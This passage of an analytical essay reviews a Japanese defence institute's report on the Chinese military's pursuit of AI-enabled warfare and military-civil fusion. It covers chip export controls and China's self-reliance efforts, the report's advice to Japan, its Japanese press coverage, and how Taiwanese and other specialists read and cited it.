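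In the NIDS report, Yatsuzuka and Iwamoto also list problems with the policy. The PLA and local governments often acted separately. In March 2020, only 15 of 30 regional inquiry lines on the PLA's procurement website were officially open. Chinese law guaranteed defence contractors a profit in proportion to their costs, so they had no reason to cut costs.

The chapter described legislation on military-civil fusion as "close to becoming law" and proposed judging Xi's political skill by how quickly it passed. Six months later, Yatsuzuka (2021), in *China's Way for an Innovation-Driven PLA*, reported that legislators had first proposed such a law in 2012 and still hadn't passed it. He blamed competing interests and private companies' distrust of the government. By the chapter's measure, Xi was doing badly. He did get part of what he wanted in December 2020, when China revised its National Defense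 Law and promised better protection for companies' intellectual property.

In the same commentary, Yatsuzuka wrote that Xi had merged 77 military research institutes into 44 and that the PLA's Academy of Military Science was rapidly hiring civilian researchers. He saw the hiring partly as a sign that the PLA struggled to train its own experts. He was less sure how far China had copied DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. In the 2021 report, he and Iwamoto cited the view that one PLA commission was modelled on DARPA, and in the commentary he cited the same view about a different committee.

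He also noticed that the PLA had to publish what it wanted to buy in order to attract private suppliers. These notices have been useful to foreigners. The Georgetown study used them, and so did the congressional committees in 2026.

### Foreign controls and China's dilemma

China's military-civil fusion made its investments abroad look more threatening. Yatsuzuka and Iwamoto give the example of Dynex Semiconductor, a British company that a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned train maker took over in 2008. The deal would not have worried a regulator looking for weapons sales, because a train company was buying parts for trains. But American researchers reported in 2019 that Dynex's power-switching technology had later helped the Chinese navy develop a catapult for launching aircraft from carriers.

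The United States responded in August 2018 with laws that closed some of these gaps. The laws allowed a government committee that had reviewed foreign takeovers to also examine smaller investments in companies with sensitive technology or data, and they made 14 categories of emerging and foundational technology subject to export restrictions. The European Union approved rules for screening investments in March 2019 but left the final decision to member states, so Yatsuzuka and Iwamoto expected the European system to have less effect.

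In the Conclusions to the NIDS report, Yatsuzuka argues that China faces a dilemma. It fears relying on American technology, so it wants to make its own. To do that quickly, it still needs foreign technology and contact with foreign researchers. But its methods and its increasingly offensive military strategy alarm the countries that could provide them.

Yatsuzuka made this point more precisely in 2021, when he described a "military-civil fusion dilemma". The companies and scientists that the PLA most wants to recruit are often those with the closest foreign ties. If they work with the PLA, or foreign governments suspect that they do, they risk losing those ties, so fusion can damage the resources it was meant to mobilise.

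This is his most original argument about technology, but he may overstate how far fusion itself caused the controls. Carnegie Endowment (2019) called it "a big reason" for American limits on Chinese investment, which suggests there were others. His own Chapter 2 describes Chinese hacking, which would have given Washington reason to restrict Chinese firms even if Xi had abandoned fusion. The United States charged five PLA officers with hacking American companies in 2014, before Xi made fusion a national strategy. The two governments agreed in September 2015 not to steal commercial secrets online, but Yatsuzuka writes that attacks from China resumed around 2017.

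Yatsuzuka returned to the dilemma in October 2022 in an article for The Strategist, *China faces major challenges in achieving goal of global technological pre-eminence*. China had risen from 13th to first in a Japanese ranking of countries by output of highly cited scientific papers, but its excellent research had not given it control over the most important technology. It had hoped to make 70% of its semiconductors by 2025, and one estimate put the share at less than 20%.

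### Chips, talent and Chinese AI models

The United States had announced much broader controls six days before that article appeared, restricting sales to China of advanced chips for AI and supercomputers. In *Can China Build a World-Class Military Using Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2023) called these controls a major obstacle because Chinese factories imported 85% of the microchips they needed for electronic products. He thought the PLA's plans for AI might fail without the best chips.

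But Takagi also gave a reason to doubt that the controls would decide the competition. He noted that Germany defeated France in 1940 with inferior tanks because it had a better idea of how to use them. If he is right, China could gain a military advantage from AI somewhat behind the best, and the dilemma would hurt its economy more than its armed forces.

China continued to pursue self-reliance. In 2022 its government issued Document 79, which set a 2027 deadline for ending dependence on Western information and communications technology, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025) by ITIF, an American think tank. China missed its semiconductor target, so it may miss this deadline too. Still, ITIF judged that China was leading in several advanced fields and catching up in others.

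China's supply of talent has also improved. In the 2021 report, Yatsuzuka and Iwamoto wrote that nearly 90% of Chinese students who earned doctorates in the United States stayed there long term. In the January 2025 commentary, Yatsuzuka still described China as the largest exporter of AI talent, but surveys from 2019 and 2022 showed that the share of leading AI researchers working in China was growing fast. Most of them worked at universities and research institutes. He suggested that private companies were less attractive because the government was so wary of large language models.

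He published that commentary on 24 January 2025, four days after the private Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The release showed that a firm with mostly Chinese-trained staff could come close to the leading American AI companies. The PLA has since used DeepSeek's models in its cyber training, so the controls did not stop China from building AI that its armed forces wanted.

These models are weaker evidence that China has escaped the dilemma. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 controls. Washington banned their sale to China a year later. DeepSeek had the people and software it needed in China, but it depended on an American supplier for its chips.

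## What did the report advise Japan to do, and how was it received there and abroad?

In his Conclusions to the NIDS report, Yatsuzuka expects China to gain more say over the still unsettled international rules for space and cyberspace, because it negotiates alongside Russia and emerging countries at the United Nations and elsewhere. He sees some benefit for Japan in this, since stable rules would help everyone. But some of the rules China wants conflict with Japanese and Western views, and if states continue their military activities without agreed rules, they may disrupt the international order.

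He also expects the contest over core technology to continue. If China pursues military-civil fusion without transparency, other governments will have more reason to apply security checks to ordinary private trade and research exchanges. He thinks the PLA will probably test new technology around Japan, and he sees the drone flights near the Senkakus as early examples.

Yatsuzuka gives most weight to the rivalry between China and the United States, which he expects to shape the international order for a long time. He writes that the "great rejuvenation" Xi has promised seems to include settling disputes with neighbouring countries on China's terms. A stronger PLA would make it riskier for the United States to intervene in one of these disputes. Japan has such a dispute with China over the Senkakus and relies on its alliance with the United States.

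### Yatsuzuka's advice to Japan

The advice takes up the book's last paragraph. Yatsuzuka wants Japan to strengthen its own defences and deepen its ties with the United States, so that the alliance can better deter and respond to an attack. He recommends strategic discussions on how to gain superiority in space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and advanced technologies such as AI. He also wants Japan to hold strategic dialogues with China, directly and in multilateral forums.

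Yatsuzuka's advice is much vaguer than the analysis before it. He names no equipment, unit, budget or deadline. He recommends nothing specific on technology controls or on rules for space and cyberspace, although he has just listed both among the consequences. He also does not suggest what Japan and China should talk about. One obvious subject was how pilots and drone operators should behave around the Senkakus, since he had warned that drones could cause misunderstandings.

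The goal of superiority also fits awkwardly with dialogue. Yatsuzuka himself writes that China's offensive strategy has alarmed its neighbours and made its political goals harder to achieve, and Japan could alarm China in the same way by seeking superiority. He may have thought the risk worth taking, but he doesn't discuss it.

### The press in November 2020

The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported on the book on 13 November 2020, the day the Japanese edition came out. In Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post ran the story as *China's military aims to use AI to dominate in cyber and outer space*, and The Japan Times (2020) carried it in Japan.

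Kyodo's article opened with the PLA's plan to use AI from private companies to strengthen its "offensive capability" in cyberspace and outer space. It then covered China's ambition to match American military power, as well as military-civil fusion, information dominance and the drones near Japan. It summarised Yatsuzuka's advice accurately, including the part about dialogue, and added topical background on American restrictions on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

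Kyodo's story left out most of the Chinese weaknesses described in the report, including the PLA's shortage of cyber specialists, its reliance on foreign suppliers and the vulnerability of its own networks. It quoted Yatsuzuka's prediction that the PLA would build up its ability to disrupt American use of cyberspace and space, but not his explanation that the purpose was to deter the United States. These omissions made China seem more aggressive than it does in his Conclusions.

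Kyodo also summarised Momma's account of intelligentized warfare, without using that term. Yatsuzuka was the only author Kyodo named, so readers would naturally have credited the account to him.

Two errors made the story more alarming. Kyodo wrote that China was pursuing fusion "through nationalization", which would mean that the state was taking over companies. Yatsuzuka and Iwamoto described a policy of letting private companies into the arms industry, which is nearly the opposite. "Nationalization" is probably a mistranslation, since the English edition has "indigenization", meaning that China makes the technology itself. The South China Morning Post's picture caption also put Chinese drones in Japan's airspace in both 2017 and 2018. The 2018 aircraft entered only the air defence identification zone, which extends well beyond national airspace and is legal for foreign aircraft to enter.

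Yatsuzuka told Kyodo in an interview that the PLA needed combat experience to develop its new methods further but had none, so it was relying on practical training instead. He said it might choose activities unlikely to escalate, such as patrols, and had already begun to do so in the East and South China Seas. His remarks give a clearer reason than his Conclusions do to expect experiments near Japan. They also make the danger easier to understand, because China could regard a drone patrol as a safe way to practise while Japan has to send up a piloted fighter.

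Yatsuzuka called this mismatch "asymmetrical" and said the report suggested how Japan's forces should deal with patrol drones in future. In his Conclusions, however, he wrote only that Japan will be compelled to respond to these situations, without saying how.

A year later, The Japan Times (2021) covered the next edition in much the same way. It reported that a Defense Ministry think tank "warned" of China's military progress, and again gave rivalry with the United States as the background, this time citing an American admiral's remark that China might try to invade Taiwan within six years. The newspaper said the PLA "has integrated" its conventional forces with the new domains, while the title of Sugiura's book refers only to the PLA's "pursuit" of better joint operations. The alarming tone of the 2020 coverage therefore probably came as much from how the press handles this series as from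 what Yatsuzuka wrote.

No Japanese-language newspaper article or broadcast about the 2021 report has been found, but Kyodo supplies newspapers across Japan, so some may well have printed its story.

### Two readings from Taiwan

The closest attention came from Taiwan. In April 2021 the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a government-backed think tank in Taipei, published a collection by Ou, Lin and colleagues (2021) about regular reports by governments and think tanks on China's military. Tsun-Yen Wang, a researcher at the institute with a doctorate from Tokyo University of Foreign Studies, wrote the essay on the NIDS series.

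Wang considers the China Security Report series more readable and useful than the institute's older annual survey of East Asia, and the institute's most representative work on China. The survey usually has room for only one chapter on China, while the China Security Report gives several specialists a whole volume. He also recommends the series because Taiwan may one day coordinate its China policy with Japan, and because he thinks Japan understands American policy towards China better than most countries do.

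Wang argues that the reports' themes follow events and Japanese policy. After a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkakus in 2010, the first two editions dealt with China's activities at sea. An edition on relations between China and Taiwan followed the change of government in Taipei in 2016. In December 2018 Japan adopted defence guidelines built around a "Multi-domain Defense Force", which gave new importance to space, cyberspace and electronic warfare. Wang presents the 2021 report, with its chapters on space and cyberspace, as a response to those guidelines. He finds this unsurprising for an official think tank and points out that even its web address is a government one.

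Wang goes further and describes the series as strategic communication, meaning the planned use of information to support policy. He writes that most Japanese people know little about military affairs and that press coverage is not always expert. In his view, a clear account of China's forces serves as "invisible" defence education and helps the government justify its policies, especially its growing defence budgets. The English and Chinese editions present Japan's case to foreign readers, as its 2013 security strategy and 2018 guidelines recommended. Wang means this as praise and wants Taiwan to learn from it.

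Wang's account conflicts with the 2021 report's statement that it gives only the researchers' own views, and with Momma's later denial that the ministry's wishes decide the themes. Wang doesn't address such statements, and his evidence is mostly timing. The guidelines came out almost two years before the report, while the Chinese white paper of July 2019 was closer in both date and subject. Wang himself explains the 2016 and 2019 editions by pointing to the Chinese white papers that preceded them, and this explanation fits the 2021 report at least as well.

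Wang also offers evidence that the institute does not simply follow the ministry. The institute moved China ahead of the Korean peninsula in its annual survey in 2017, but the ministry did so in its white paper only in 2019. He concludes that the researchers were quicker than the ministry to take the Chinese threat seriously.

Yatsuzuka's advice departed little from existing policy. His call for strength in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum repeats the priorities of the 2018 guidelines. He was working in the ministry around the time the government adopted them, though neither fact means that anyone told him what to write.

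The English abstract of Wang's essay credits the series with winning popular support for defence policy, but Wang cites no readership figures or survey of readers. He cites a November 2020 poll in which 89.7% of Japanese respondents had a poor impression of China. The main reason they gave was Chinese government ships and aircraft entering the waters and airspace around the Senkakus, which they could learn about from the news without reading the series.

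Wang gives the 2021 report only a table entry and a few sentences, and doesn't test its argument about AI, deterrence or fusion. His table also wrongly lists the edition as having no column, when it has one on unrestricted warfare.

Tzu-chieh Hung and Ming-te Hung did notice that subject in the same collection, where they compare the NIDS series with their own institute's annual report on China, which grew from five chapters in 2018 to twelve in 2020. They use the 2021 NIDS report as an example of how a single theme can give readers a systematic understanding of the PLA. Their institute's 2020 report did not discuss the PLA's overall strategic thinking and was more scattered as a result, though it covered several subjects they thought deserved attention. They decline to say which approach is better. Much of their praise applies to Momma's chapter, which supplies the strategic history.

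An early 2021 essay on Chinese defence white papers by another specialist, Si-Fu Ou, doesn't mention Yatsuzuka but raises a harder question about his argument, which relied heavily on a phrase about intelligent warfare in the 2019 edition. Ou regards the papers largely as public relations, and his summary of that edition covers world-class forces, command reforms and troop cuts but omits the phrase. Yatsuzuka's reading has nonetheless held up.

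### Who has cited it, and for what?

In the United States, Andrew Erickson, a Naval War College professor who runs a widely read website on China's military, posted a notice titled *Latest China Security Report from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS)* in July 2021. He praised the series for its "meticulous analysis" and graphics, reproduced some of the graphics, and linked to earlier editions. The notice would have helped American specialists find the report, but Erickson did not discuss the report's argument.

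Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, cited the report in a February 2023 article on China's plans for a world-class military. He cites page 2 for the statement that Chinese researchers "insist" the PLA can overtake American forces by using AI. That page is from Yatsuzuka's Introduction, but the footnote names only the institute. Takagi's claim is also stronger than Yatsuzuka's, which was that the PLA believed a group of new technologies, including AI, "may enable" it to overtake.

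Takagi took more from an article that Yatsuzuka published in Japanese in October 2020, a month before the report. He relies on it for the four main ways the PLA wants to use AI: autonomous weapons, processing large amounts of information, faster decisions and cognitive warfare. In *New Tech, New Concepts*, he cites the same article for the main features of intelligentized warfare and for the claim that only a few theorists discussed it in the 2000s. Both times he misspells Yatsuzuka's name as "Yatsuka", which makes the citations harder to find.

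Takagi cites Sugiura's 2022 edition for a definition of intelligentized warfare. The English wording is the same as in Yatsuzuka's Introduction a year earlier. The definition is Li Minghai's and had appeared in two NIDS reports by then, but Takagi attributes it to "several Chinese researchers".

The journal of CISTEC, a Japanese centre for information on export controls, also cites Yatsuzuka's article rather than the report. It uses the article as its source on a Chinese plan, first published in 2017, to reach intelligentized warfare in three stages. In the first stage, up to 2020, the PLA would mainly add AI to existing equipment and to systems that help commanders make decisions. A diagram in the chapter by Yatsuzuka and Iwamoto draws on an earlier article in the same journal.

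These citations show that Japanese specialists found Yatsuzuka's work useful, mostly as a guide to Chinese sources. They are weaker evidence of influence, because neither Takagi nor the CISTEC journal credits him with changing a policy or settling a dispute. Takagi's 2023 article listed the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, among his affiliations. Beyond that, no citation of the 2021 report in American government, think-tank or academic work is known, though footnotes that name only NIDS are easy to miss. No detailed critique of Yatsuzuka's argument is known either.

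No response from China's foreign ministry, defence ministry or state media is known, even though NIDS published the report in Chinese. Beijing does protest against Japanese documents. In April 2021, Japan's foreign minister presented the new Diplomatic Bluebook, the government's yearly account of its foreign policy. China's foreign ministry accused Japan of smearing China and interfering in its internal affairs, and complained through diplomatic channels, as Xing, Wang and Wu reported in *日本新版300余页外交蓝皮书提及中国273次* for the state-run Global Times. But the Bluebook was official policy and criticised China over Hong Kong and Xinjiang, whereas the NIDS report was a study by four researchers of material published mostly by PLA officers themselves.
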